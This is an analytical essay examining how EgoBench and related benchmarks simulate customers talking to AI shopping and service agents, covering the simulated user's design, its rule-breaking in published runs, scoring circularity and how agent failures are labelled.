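### Should the user model see the images?

Giving the simulated user a text description instead of the video has practical advantages. One description can serve every task on a video. The user starts with the same facts whichever agent it talks to, and the designers can leave out anything it shouldn't reveal. Text also uses fewer tokens (units of text or image data). Liu and colleagues note that sending the video again with each call greatly increases the number of tokens an agent uses. A user that watched the video would see a similar increase.

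The quality of a text-based user depends on who writes the description. Liu and colleagues state that they did not use generative AI to create synthetic data, which suggests that people wrote EgoBench's descriptions. This is manageable for 68 videos, but a larger benchmark might use a model, and models often make mistakes in this task. *EgoAVU* (2026), a study of first-person videos with sound, found errors in 82 of 200 captions from a direct method and in 21 of 200 from its own improved method. Some captions got sounds wrong, which would matter little at a wine shelf, but others left out important actions. EgoBench reuses each description across tasks, so even the improved method's error rate of 10.5% would affect about seven of its videos and, on average, more than 160 tasks.

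Even an accurate description can't cover every question. A user model that saw the video could check the cap when the agent mentioned it, as a person would. EgoBench's user model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, could do this, since Liu and colleagues also test it as an agent with the video. It completes 24.03% of the easy-mode tasks in that role. Many of its failures have causes other than misreading the video, but a model that misreads a label as an agent would probably misread it as a user too.

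Mi and colleagues examined 100 runs of their best trained agent and found 53 failures, 25 of them caused by confusing one object with another. Their agent is a small model, and a larger one would probably do better. Still, a simulated user that made such mistakes could ask for the wrong object or reject the right one.

The mistakes would also affect some agents more than others. Suppose the simulated user and the agent run on the same model, and both mistake another bottle for the one with the gold cap. The user doesn't object, although a real shopper would have noticed the error. An agent built on a different model might choose the right bottle and the user would tell it that it was wrong. A user that sees the images could therefore favour agents that make the same mistakes as it does. A text-based user avoids this bias because its errors come from the description or from how the model fills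 gaps in it.

A benchmark could combine the two designs. The simulated user would rely on a description that a person had checked, and a model with access to the video would answer only the questions that the description didn't cover. Designers could have a person check these answers against the video and add the correct ones to the description, so that later agents would get the same answer to the same question.

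## How does a simulated user give conditional instructions over several turns?

In a conditional instruction, what the agent should do depends on a fact it must first find out. The budget shopper's task contains one, because the agent can't know what to put in the cart until it has searched for cheaper wines. In EgoBench's dialogue modes, the simulated user gives the agent such a task one step at a time. When it reaches a condition, it has to explain what the agent should do in every case without working out which case applies.

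Liu and colleagues illustrate the rules with a student who has 10 dollars (10 yuan in some versions) and wants two bottles of the green mineral water in front of them, or only one if the money isn't enough. The agent has to recognise the bottle, look up its price and double it. If a bottle costs 5 dollars or less, the agent should buy two, and if it costs between 5 and 10 dollars, the agent should buy one. If it costs more than 10 dollars, the literal instruction is still to buy one, which the student can't afford.

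### Three models behind one customer

EgoBench divides the simulated user's work among three roles, each with its own prompt: an Actor, an Evaluator and a Summarizer. In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B plays all three. The agent opens with a standard greeting, and each turn then goes as follows:

1. The Actor writes a message. It works from the task, the scene description, a summary of the conversation and the agent's latest reply.
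2. The Evaluator passes or fails the message on four tests.
3. If the message fails any test, the Evaluator suggests a correction in one sentence and the Actor rewrites the message once.
4. The Evaluator scores the rewrite, and the program sends it to the agent whatever the scores are.
5. The agent makes any tool calls it needs and replies in words.
6. The Summarizer updates the summary, which has at most three sentences and covers only what the conversation has already settled.

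The conversation ends when the Actor writes a stop word or after ten turns.

Each of the Evaluator's tests checks for a way language models tend to fail as customers. Role consistency checks whether the user starts acting as the assistant, for example by offering to "help you complete the purchase". Instruction following checks whether the user stays within the task's limits, invents details or describes objects incompletely. A user also fails this test by agreeing to remove something that was already in the cart. Resilience requires the user to resist sales talk and leave conditional decisions to the agent. Contextual robustness requires the user to correct errors, such as the wrong customer ID, and to bring a conversation about films back to the water.

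The second set of scores has no effect on the run, so the Evaluator can make bad messages less common but can't block them. If a rewrite also fails, the agent has to respond to it, and the run still counts towards the agent's result. The program keeps the scores in its log, so the designers could exclude such runs or report them separately.

The published algorithm also appears to have a bug. After a rewrite, it keeps the rejected message and the Evaluator's feedback until a later draft passes. The Actor therefore begins the next turn with an instruction to revise its old message, even though the agent has since replied. In one published run, the user asks whether two wines are bitter, gets an answer, and then asks again in almost the same words. The leftover feedback could explain this, but so could a poor summary, and the released code may differ from the published algorithm.

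The Actor receives the summary instead of the full conversation, so if the Summarizer records a step as finished too early, the user skips it and the agent never receives a request that it is scored on fulfilling. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) has the simulated user track its own progress. Its prompt, ReUST, makes the user model keep a structured record of which options it has tried, what the last turn returned and what to do next. This record helped simulated users follow workflows with retries and fallbacks more faithfully. The advantage of a separate Summarizer is that a different prompt checks progress, but it adds another place where details can get lost.

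### Who chooses the branch

The Actor's prompt sets three rules for conditional instructions. The simulated user may raise only one step per message, must state the actions for both outcomes together, and must never do calculations or analysis itself. The student could therefore ask for two bottles of the green water, or one if two cost more than 10 dollars, which is the kind of request real customers also make.

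The conversation becomes less natural once the agent reports the price. If the agent says that the student can't afford two bottles and the user replies that they'll buy only one, the user fails the resilience test in the Evaluator's prompt. The user should instead repeat the whole condition and let the agent apply it.

Liu and colleagues' own examples don't apply this rule consistently:

| What the agent has just told the user | How the user responds | Verdict |
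|---|---|---|
| There isn't enough money for two | Decides to buy only one | Fails on resilience |
| There isn't enough money for two, so the user should raise the budget | Refuses and decides to buy only one | Correct on resilience |
| Each bottle costs 6 yuan | Works out that two cost 12 yuan and decides to buy one | Passes on instruction following |
| A premium water costs 12 yuan a bottle | Repeats the budget and the fallback | Passes all four tests |

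In the first two responses, the user picks the branch. They differ mainly because the user in the second also resists pressure to spend more. The third example passes only on instruction following, so an Evaluator could still fail it on resilience. But it shows the user doing the arithmetic that the Actor's prompt forbids. A language model that has to reconcile these examples may pass a reply in one run and fail a similar one in the next.

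There is a good reason for leaving the choice to the agent, which is that agents sometimes choose wrongly. In a published kitchen run, the date is May 11, 2026, and the user wants a green ingredient added to a recipe only if it hasn't expired. The agent finds that the asparagus expired on May 10, reports that it is still good, and changes the menu. If the user had compared the dates and told the agent to skip the asparagus, this mistake would never have appeared. (The published excerpt starts partway through the conversation, so it's unclear whether the user had told the agent the date.)

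A check of the final result can't detect when a simulated user does the agent's work. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulated users, describes a case in which the user wants a guesthouse in the city centre, or any central accommodation if there is none. If several places remain, the user should ask for expensive ones, and if several of those remain, it should ask the agent to choose the cheapest. The agent finds two expensive hotels, at £147 and £237, and the user immediately books the one at £147. The booking is correct, so it passes the final-state check, although the agent never had to compare the prices. A model judge that reads the conversation marks the user down for skipping the last step.

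EgoBench has a list of required tool calls, so the agent must at least look up the facts. But comparing two prices doesn't require a tool call. If the simulated user makes the comparison, the agent can pass both of EgoBench's checks without making it.

The hotel customer nevertheless did what most people would do on seeing two prices. Once the agent has reported that the money won't cover two bottles, that fact is what Clark and Brennan call common ground. A customer who then repeats "if the money isn't enough" seems not to have heard, or not to believe it. The user does this in the dispute over the black bottle. After getting the agent's answer about the taste, a real shopper would just ask for the bottle in their right hand, but the user's next message explains what to do if both wines are bitter, if both cost the same, if only one is bitter and if neither is.

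That shorter request would still test whether the agent can recognise the bottle, but not whether it can match a fact to the right case. In the water example the rule protects little, because the agent has already made the comparison and only one action follows from it. A narrower rule could let the user accept the agent's conclusion if it is correct, but forbid the user to reach that conclusion first. The program would need the correct answer to apply this rule, since a user that can't do sums could otherwise confirm the agent's mistake.

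### Other ways to deliver a condition

Because the user states every case in advance, the agent also never has to ask what the user would accept instead, which is often the hard part of real service work. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that help people find social services, includes cases in which nothing matches the user's stated requirements. The agent has to notice the empty result, ask whether the user can relax a requirement, and search again without changing the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B identified exactly the right services in 85.00% of the cases with a direct match and 38.33% of those that needed a fallback. GPT-5.4's score fell less, from 72.50% to 55.83%. Some agents gave up when a search came back empty, while others broadened it too far or forgot an earlier requirement. EgoBench can detect a forgotten requirement, but its user supplies the fallback before the agent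 needs to ask.

τ-bench's user prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reproduces, takes a looser approach. The user reveals only what the current step needs and uses its own words. There is no rule about conditionals, so the customer with the water bottle and the office chair can hear what each option would save and then decide. This is closer to how people shop, but the user model may choose wrongly, and the agent would then fail for following its customer's wishes.

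In *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, a branch is a customer reaction that occurs only if the agent behaves in a certain way. For example, if the agent looks up an order and tells the customer that it has arrived, the customer replies that they never received it, and the test is how the agent handles the dispute. If the agent doesn't look up the order, the customer never reacts this way, and the judge assesses what the agent did instead, such as stating a delivery status it hadn't checked. The customer therefore learns things in a believable order, and the agent gets information only by taking the steps that reveal it. The drawback is that two agents may face different parts of the same task, whereas EgoBench's user is supposed to put the same conditions to every agent.

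### Easy, hard and static modes

EgoBench has three modes of interaction, which differ in how the user delivers the task and how much it cooperates.

| | Dynamic Easy | Dynamic Hard | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the task | One step per message | One step per message, with a vague start | Everything in one message |
| Customer ID | In the first message | No rule to volunteer it | In the message |
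| Attitude | Cooperative | Impatient, reluctant to admit mistakes | Clear and direct |
| Irrelevant remarks | None planned | One at the end of every message | None |
| Misperception of the scene | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

In Dynamic Easy, the user does some of the agent's planning by raising the steps in order. The user can also object if the agent offers a bitter wine when asked for a sweet one. In Static mode, the agent has to plan the whole task and choose every branch itself. The user's message ends with a fixed request to ask no further questions and finish everything before replying. If the agent asks a question anyway, Liu and colleagues class the failure as a formatting error, even when a sensible assistant would have asked.

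The Dynamic Hard user complains about long answers, stiff language and technical terms, and it may give up after one unhelpful reply. The program also adds a random sentence about the general setting to each message, so the agent has to pick out the request.

In the published hard run, some of this chatter is misleading. The user remarks that it has always made sure its savoury wines were sugar-free. When the agent points out that the cart contains 18.5 grams of sugar and offers alternatives, the user replies that it didn't ask for recommendations. A human shop assistant might well have made the same offer. The user also mentions having changed a wine's price, discount and tax rate, which customers don't do. These remarks test whether an agent can ignore distractions, but they imitate small talk poorly.

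The hard mode's rules also conflict with the Evaluator's. The Actor's hard-mode prompt allows the user to misperceive things, but the Evaluator's prompt requires it to fail any user who invents visual details. If the Evaluator applies its prompt as written, it will tell the Actor to correct mistakes that hard mode allows, and only the mistakes that remain after the rewrite will reach the agent.

EgoBench's hard mode combines several difficulties, so it's unclear from a lower score which one caused it. HoosierHelp tests different kinds of difficult users separately. Self-contradictory users were the hardest for its agents. With rambling users, several models still found many of the right services but made more mistakes in their tool calls. Similar separate tests in EgoBench would show whether its agents struggle with impatience, irrelevant remarks or false descriptions.

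### Rule-breaking in the published runs

Liu and colleagues publish four multi-turn conversations about wine, and in three of them the user breaks the rule about leaving decisions to the agent. In the clearest case, the agent should check a tax rate if the left-hand bottle costs less than 200 yuan. The agent reports a price of 90, and the user makes the comparison itself before asking for the tax rate. In the other two, the agent has already chosen the right-hand bottle, and the user tells it to go ahead. Most people would consider this reply normal, but a very similar one about the water fails under the Evaluator's prompt.

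The user also breaks the rule of one step per message. In two of the conversations, it states a condition with all its cases and adds a final calculation in the same message. This makes the dialogue more like Static mode, because the agent has to plan several actions from one request. The third message of the published easy run ends with an irrelevant remark, which should happen only in the hard mode.

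A more serious error is that the user leaves out part of an instruction. The bitter-wine task asks for two bottles of the cheaper wine if both wines are bitter. In both the easy and the hard runs, the user asks for "the cheaper one" and doesn't mention two bottles, whereas the static user states the quantity correctly. The omission did no harm because neither wine was bitter. If both had been, an agent that followed the user's request would have added one bottle and failed, because the correct cart contained two.

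In the kitchen run with the asparagus, the user seems to have picked up the Evaluator's vocabulary. It asks the agent either to "handle this conditional logic and branch determination" or to propose a workaround. A home cook wouldn't use the quoted phrase. The agent then adds an asparagus recipe to the menu and calls this a workaround. Liu and colleagues classify the failure as a risky operation by the agent. The agent did get the expiry date wrong, but the user had asked for the workaround. The task doesn't include a workaround, and the Actor's prompt forbids accepting alternatives.

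### What the pass rates measure

Liu and colleagues measure how often the user keeps to its rules with a score called All Success. A model judge gives every user message a 1 or a 0 on each of the four tests. Let s(d,t,m) be the score of message t in run d on test m, and let N be the number of runs. Then

All Success = (1/N) × Σ_d ∏_t ∏_m s(d,t,m)

The products equal 1 only if every message in the run passes every test. Suppose a simulated user has four conversations with five messages each, and one message fails one test. Then 19 of the 20 messages pass, or 95%, but only three of the four runs do, so the user's All Success is 0.75. Longer conversations give the user more chances to fail, so an agent that prolongs the conversation can lower the user's score.

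| User model | Set-up | Instruction following | Resilience | All Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Single model | 0.7122 | 0.8567 | 0.6685 |
| Qwen3-32B | Single model after extra training | 0.9002 | 0.9916 | 0.8502 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Single model | 0.9105 | 0.9509 | 0.8935 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Three roles | 0.9871 | 0.9810 | 0.9772 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Single model | 0.9533 | 0.9982 | 0.9403 |
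| GPT-5.6-luna | Three roles | 0.9679 | 0.9983 | 0.9676 |

With three roles instead of a single model, the share of runs with at least one failure falls from 10.65% to 2.28% for Qwen3.5 and from 5.97% to 3.24% for GPT-5.6-luna. If every run had five messages and failures were independent, the share of Qwen3.5's messages without a failure would rise from about 97.8% to 99.5%. Most of Qwen3.5's improvement is in following instructions.

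The extra training brought the much smaller Qwen3-32B close to the untrained Qwen3.5 working alone. Liu and colleagues first trained it on correct messages written by Qwen3.5, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, on 1,308 cases where a user had responded incorrectly. According to the judge's prompt, its scores feed directly into this training. The smaller model was therefore trained to meet the criteria the judge later used to grade it, so its improvement may not carry over to other standards of good user behaviour.

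The three-role user has a similar advantage, because its Evaluator uses the same prompt that is used to grade the finished runs. If a message fails, the Actor receives advice based on that prompt and tries again before the final grading. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses search systems, calls this problem circularity, meaning that the evaluation signal leaks into the system under test and inflates its score. The rewritten messages do fit the rules better, at least as a model reads them, but the pass rates can't reveal a fault that the shared prompt overlooks or describes inconsistently.

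Using the same model for both jobs would make the problem worse. The appendix that defines the scores names the grading prompt but not the model that applied it. If Qwen3.5 was the judge, that might help explain why the three-role set-up improved Qwen3.5 more than GPT-5.6-luna, although GPT-5.6-luna also had less room to improve. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which studies automatic grading of reports, found that using a judge from a different model family and grounding it explicitly in source documents protected its method against circularity. For EgoBench, the equivalent would be an independent judge with an accurate account of the video.

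The judge's prompt also limits it to the current exchange, so the repeated question about bitter wine might look reasonable to it. Ma and colleagues give the judge of their simulated user the full conversation, the user's hidden instruction and the pictures. That judge can check whether the user waited for the agent to ask before clarifying something, and it can compare a visual claim with the pictures.

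The rule-breaking in the published wine conversations is hard to reconcile with a resilience score of 0.9810. Published examples aren't a random sample, and some may predate the current prompts. Still, Liu and colleagues use two of the three conversations in which the user chose a branch to illustrate the easy and hard modes. The judge may apply the rule less strictly than its prompt requires. That would make the user sound more natural, but it would also make the pass rate weaker evidence of who made the decisions.

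Liu and colleagues don't compare the simulated user with real people, and they state in their submission checklist that the work involved no research with human subjects. *All Success* therefore measures how well the user follows its script, as judged by a model. Following the script strictly can even make the user less realistic when it gives conditional instructions, since a customer who said "just one, then" would lose marks.

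Having people read the messages would be a modest first step. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use everyday apps, reviewed 312 of its simulated user's responses for whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly, and found four (1.3%) incorrect. This kind of review still relies on a judgement of what people would say rather than a record of what they said, but it doesn't rely on the prompt that shaped the responses. If 99.5% of the messages from EgoBench's user really are correct, people reading 312 of them should find one or two mistakes.

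## How do agents score, and how much depends on the simulated user?

The best agent on EgoBench, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, completes about a third of the tasks. Liu and colleagues tested eight models that accept video, each in all three interaction modes. The table gives their Joint Success Rates in percent from the October 2026 version, with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B simulating the user. The last two columns average the three modes, the first with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the user and the second with GPT-5.6-luna.

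| Agent | Dynamic Easy | Dynamic Hard | Static | Average, Qwen3.5 user | Average, GPT-5.6-luna user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.21 | 27.03 | 41.60 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 24.68 | 15.93 | 26.00 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 24.03 | 16.60 | 16.79 | 19.1 | 22.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.26 | 15.04 | 18.86 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 24.84 | 17.23 | 8.30 | 16.8 | 17.5 |
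| GLM-5V-Turbo | 11.23 | 11.95 | 16.94 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Omni | 12.52 | 5.03 | 4.59 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.27 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Several of these models date from the first half of 2026, and no Claude or GPT model appears as an agent, so the table doesn't show how the best agents of late 2026 would score. The abstract still gives Gemini-3.1-Pro's average as 19.43%, a figure from an earlier version of the benchmark with 1,045 tasks in four scenarios. The rise to 34.95% isn't evidence that agents have improved, because the tasks differ between versions even though the agent has the same name.

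Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With 1,590 tasks, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about two points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the tasks share 68 videos and an agent that misreads one label may fail several tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus is second in Dynamic Easy by 0.16 points, or two to three tasks, and the agents in second to fifth place are nearly tied. Gemini-3.1-Pro leads by more than nine points in every mode, so it is very probably the best of the eight at these tasks.

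Liu and colleagues calculate the scores from the runs completed so far, and some runs are missing. Gemini-3.1-Pro appears to be affected, because its 36.21% doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 1,590 (575 successes would give 36.16% and 576 would give 36.23%). The three scores for Qwen3.6-Plus do match whole numbers of tasks (395, 274 and 132). If Gemini's missing runs are mostly ones that crashed or took very long, its score may be a little too high.

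The whole numbers also suggest that each agent tried each task once per mode. If so, the scores can't show whether an agent that completed a task would complete it again, which τ-bench measures with pass^k.

### Replacing the model that plays the user

The ranking of the eight agents stays the same when GPT-5.6-luna plays the user. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's score changes the most, rising by 3.7 points. This gain is probably real, because each average covers up to 4,770 runs and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points. GPT-5.6-luna seems slightly easier for agents to work with, since six score higher with it and only MiMo-V2.5-Omni scores lower.

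The averages probably understate how much the user model matters in conversation, because they include Static mode, in which the user only restates the task in one message. If the Static scores didn't change, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro gained about 5.6 points on average in the two dynamic modes. Separate results for each mode would show whether this is right.

The swap also provides some evidence on whether an agent benefits from talking to a copy of itself, whose messages might be easier for it to follow. Qwen3.5, which is both an agent and the usual user, scored about three points higher with GPT-5.6-luna as the user, while the other seven agents gained 1.4 points on average.

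However, both user models work from the same prompts, and a model judge found that each followed the rules in about 97% of runs. The swap therefore shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which of two rule-following models plays the user, but it can't show how much the ranking depends on the prompts.

### Changing how the user behaves

The script matters much more, as two agents show. In Dynamic Easy, where the user raises one step at a time, Qwen3.6-Plus completes more than twice as many tasks as GLM-5V-Turbo. In Static, where the user states everything at once, it completes about half as many as GLM-5V-Turbo and falls from second place to sixth, while GLM-5V-Turbo rises from seventh to fourth. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

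So which of the two is the better agent depends on how the user delivers the task. The Static result is more relevant to an assistant that takes a complete errand and works through it alone, and the Dynamic Easy result to one that helps a shopper along the way. The average over the modes puts Qwen3.6-Plus 3.4 points ahead and doesn't show the reversal.

The impatient user in Dynamic Hard affects the agents more evenly. Six agents score between seven and just over nine points lower than in Dynamic Easy, and the ranking changes little. GLM-5V-Turbo scores slightly higher, and Qwen3-VL-235B scores only 3.27% in Dynamic Easy, so it cannot fall as far as the others.

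### Why conversation helps some agents

Liu and colleagues expected the agents to do better in Static mode because they wouldn't have to draw out missing details or handle a difficult user. Three agents did better in Static mode than in Dynamic Easy, and five did worse.

They argue that a conversation can help because the user does part of the agent's planning by making requests step by step, and because the user can object to mistakes. They base this on reading individual runs, which can show that both happen but not how often either changes the result.

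The two parts of the joint score provide further evidence. The last column of the next table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent made every required call but still left the database in the wrong state.

| Agent | Mode | All required calls | Correct final state | Both | All calls, wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Dynamic Easy | 47.08 | 40.86 | 36.21 | 10.87 |
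| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Static | 43.82 | 52.65 | 41.60 | 2.22 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Dynamic Easy | 18.01 | 14.85 | 11.23 | 6.78 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Static | 19.90 | 23.50 | 16.94 | 2.96 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Dynamic Easy | 30.25 | 29.43 | 24.84 | 5.41 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Static | 9.94 | 12.39 | 8.30 | 1.64 |

Seven of the eight agents made all the required calls more often in Dynamic Easy than in Static, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so three times as often. This fits the idea that a user who asks for each step keeps the agent from skipping any. In Static, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached the correct final state in 52.65% of tasks, but in about a fifth of those it had missed a required call. It may have skipped questions whose answers didn't affect the cart.

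But conversation also leads to more errors, which Liu and colleagues don't discuss. All eight agents were more likely in Dynamic Easy than in Static to make every required call and still end with the wrong database. Gemini-3.1-Pro did this in about one task in nine in Dynamic Easy, compared with one in 45 in Static. These extra errors outweighed its gain from covering more steps, so its joint score was higher in Static.

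An agent in conversation has more chances to make an unwanted change. It may add a bottle before hearing the rest of the request, or add a second one when the simulated user repeats itself. The simulated user may be at fault in some of these runs, but the scores don't separate them from runs where the agent made the mistake.

The low Static scores may also come from conflicting instructions rather than poor planning or error checking. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to ask up to three questions when a request is ambiguous, but the static user's message forbids questions. An agent that asks anyway uses up its only reply, and the run fails. Across all tasks, Qwen3.6-Plus made 55.43% of the required calls in Dynamic Easy and 24.71% in Static. Poor planning could produce a drop like this, but so could many runs ending early with a question. The published error figures average the three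 modes, so they don't show which happened.

### Separating planning from error checking

Planning is probably the more important of the two reasons that Liu and colleagues give, because the simulated user can recognise few mistakes. It asked for a sweet wine, so it can object to a bitter one. But it can't see the bottle or look up a price, so it can't tell when the agent has identified the wrong wine or misread the database. In the published dispute over the black bottle, the user's objection was itself unsupported.

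Longer conversations also don't seem to be enough for a weak agent to score well. MiMo-V2.5-Omni and Qwen3-VL-235B took at least as many rounds as the best agents but scored much lower. This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show whether an extra round would help any one of them.

Error checking could still affect the ranking if some agents make better use of it. In an unrelated project, *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026), a simulated user gave repeated feedback in 32 long scenarios, which averaged 90 tool calls each. Models differed considerably in how well they corrected themselves after feedback.

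An experiment could separate the two effects by testing every agent with four versions of the user:

| | Never objects | Objects to mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| States the whole task at once | Version A | Version B |
| Raises one step at a time | Version C | Version D |

Version D is close to Dynamic Easy. Version A resembles Static, except that the agent could ask questions. The user would need to answer the agent's questions the same way in all four versions, or the ban on questions would again affect the result. In version C, the user would go on to the next step even if the agent had just offered a bitter wine.

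Suppose an agent completes 12% of tasks with version A, 14% with B, 22% with C and 25% with D. Giving one step at a time would then add 10 or 11 percentage points, and objections would add two or three. Objections might help more when steps are given one at a time, because the agent could fix a mistake before building on it.

A cheaper test could start from existing conversations in which the user objected. The designers would restore the conversation and the database to the point just before the objection and continue twice, once with the objection and once with the user moving on. Comparing past runs with and without objections wouldn't be enough, because users object mainly when the agent has already gone wrong. The runs with objections would probably score lower even if the objections helped.

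### How a failed run gets its label

Most failures, according to Liu and colleagues, come from perception or logic. They assign each failed run a single cause with a program that goes through five tests in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. **Format.** The agent made no tool call, or its calls were badly formed. In Static mode, this category also includes asking the user for more information.
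2. **Perception.** The agent never looked up one of the objects in the answer key.
3. **Hallucination.** A tool call contained the wrong customer ID.
4. **Logic.** At least one required call is missing.
5. **Risky operation.** The agent made all the required calls, but the final database is wrong.

The order prevents the program from counting one mistake twice. The labels are broader or narrower than their names suggest. "Hallucination" covers only customer IDs, so if an agent invents a wine's country of origin, the program puts that error in another category.

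The perception test infers whether the agent saw the object from what the agent looked up, and this inference can be wrong. In the published Static run of the bitter-wine task, the agent named both bottles in its reply but looked up only Riunite Moscato by name. It didn't need to look up Mouton Cadet, because a search for bitter wines had already shown that neither bottle was on the list. If the agent had then made a mistake with the cart, and the answer key included both names, the program would have recorded a perception error for a bottle that the agent had identified.

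The test can also miss perception errors, because an agent that can't tell which bottle the user means may look up many products, including the right one. In the failed search for a French wine, the agent looked up 26 prices in a single turn. The program also accepts partial matches between names, which is sensible when an agent writes "Riunite" for "Riunite Moscato". But many wine names in the database begin with "Chateau", and a loose enough match could confuse two of them.

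The program can label a mistake a perception error even when a misleading user caused it, because it compares tool calls with the answer key and doesn't read the conversation. It would probably have done so if the agent had believed the user in the dispute over the black bottle.

Other mistakes by the simulated user would also count against the agent. In the bitter-wine task, the user left out the quantity, which would probably have led to a logic error if both wines had been bitter. None of the five error categories covers user mistakes, so the published error shares are an upper limit on what the agents got wrong by themselves.

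Designers could test perception more directly by showing the agent the video again, without a conversation, and asking it to name the objects in the task. The annotators have recorded the visual facts needed to mark the answers. If the agent named the right-hand bottle correctly but chose another one in conversation, the error would more likely come from the user's description or the agent's planning than from its vision.

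### Differences between scenarios

The joint score, averaged over the eight agents and three modes, was 22.86% in Household, 21.38% in Retail, 16.66% in Kitchen, 13.31% in Warehouse and 9.05% in Restaurant. These averages include very weak agents, so the best agent's Restaurant score is probably well above 9.05%.

Liu and colleagues explain the order mainly by how hard the objects are to recognise. Household objects are familiar, and shop products have distinctive packaging and positions. Warehouses are cluttered and contain unusual equipment. Restaurant menus are dense with similar dishes, which the agent then has to filter by nutrition, allergens and the customer's preferences.

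The published household task partly supports this explanation, because it requires harder reasoning than the wine task. The agent has to check whether each of two objects is in use on the day, compare the kinds of care their manuals require, and work out when to retire or replace one of them. If reasoning were the main difficulty, Household would probably score lower than Retail. However, its high score could be partly due to a shortcut, since the household tools list every item by name.

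The type of setting may also be a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Samsung's language-model team and several universities studied this with LiveClawBench, a set of 134 personal-assistant tasks. According to 机器之心's article on the benchmark, *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026), a task's domain explained about 9.6% of the variation in strong models' scores. A profile of what made the task difficult, such as having to work across several services or infer a goal the user hadn't stated, explained about 18.6%.

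EgoBench's published averages imply that, with all agents and modes pooled, the scenario accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether a run succeeds. This isn't directly comparable with the LiveClawBench figures, because success or failure on a single run is a noisy measure. Still, a shop choosing an agent would learn more from scores grouped by the number of objects to identify, the number of lookups and the number of conditions than by scenario. EgoBench's task texts and answer keys already contain most of the information needed for this grouping.

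## What changes when the simulated user also acts in the scene?

EgoBench's shopper holds two bottles but does nothing with them during the conversation, because the video has already ended. Only the agent changes the database. Many kinds of help require the user to act too, so a simulated user for these tasks must be able to act as well as talk. For example, if a customer's phone loses its signal, a support agent can check the account, but the customer has to restart the phone and report what happens.

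### Customers with tools of their own

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built such a user for text-only customer service in *τ²-Bench*. They kept τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and added 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The customer may have no service, no mobile data or no picture messaging, and one task can combine up to nine separate problems. The agent has to talk the customer through any fix that only the customer can make.

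One reason for giving the user tools was to make it more reliable. A retail customer in τ-bench has only a written instruction to go on, so it may guess at missing details. A telecom customer can use a tool to check its phone's state and report the result, and it can do only what its tools allow.

To test this, two annotators read each of 200 conversations and looked for mistakes by the simulated user. They counted a mistake as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

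| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The fall in total errors is too large to be chance, but the difference between three and six critical errors could be. The tools may not explain the whole fall either, since a program assembled the telecom tasks from standard parts. Giving tools to the airline and retail customers would be a fairer test, but Barres and colleagues had not yet tried it.

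The airline figure is less reassuring than the one from the original τ-bench, where the simulated user's mistakes caused 2% to 4% of failed airline runs. GPT-4.1, which played both agent and user in the conversations that the annotators read, failed about 44% of the airline tasks. If 13% of conversations contained a critical user error, the simulated user could have caused up to three in ten of those failures.

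Guiding a user is also harder than doing the work alone. With all the tools and a written summary of the problem, GPT-4.1 solved 18 percentage points more of the telecom tasks than it did with a customer, and o4-mini solved 25 points more. Critical user errors could account for up to six of GPT-4.1's 18 points, and the rest probably comes from the difficulty of giving instructions.

These scores are now out of date. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, while GPT-5.2 reached 98.7% in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. An agent can score that high only if critical user errors occur in at most 1.3% of conversations, so the 6% rate can't apply to those runs. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released τ³-bench. It corrects faulty tasks in the older domains and adds a banking domain with 698 internal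 documents, as well as voice calls in which the simulated caller can interrupt.

### An assistant that can only watch and advise

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, give all the actions to the user. The AI system under test, which they call the assistant, sees what the user is doing and can comment on it, but can't touch anything. The user works in one of three simulated settings: a cooking game with recipes such as fish and chips, a furnished home, or a copy of the iPhone's Settings app. In the first two, a run goes like this:

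1. The simulator carries out the next action in the user's queue. It updates its record of where every object is and what state it is in, and draws a new view.
2. The assistant receives recent views every two ticks, a tick being about 1.2 seconds of simulated time. It writes a message or stays silent, and it can raise a flag if it notices a mistake.
3. The message reaches the user after a delay, during which the user keeps working.
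4. The user model decides whether to reply, and keeps, extends or replaces its queue of actions.
5. When the run ends, the program checks whether the final state meets the goal and whether the user finished in time.

The program sets a generous deadline by taking the length of an error-free run, adding an allowance for planned interruptions, and doubling the total. The phone tasks work similarly, except that simulated time moves forward only when the user makes a gesture, so a slow assistant is not penalized.

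### When good advice arrives too late

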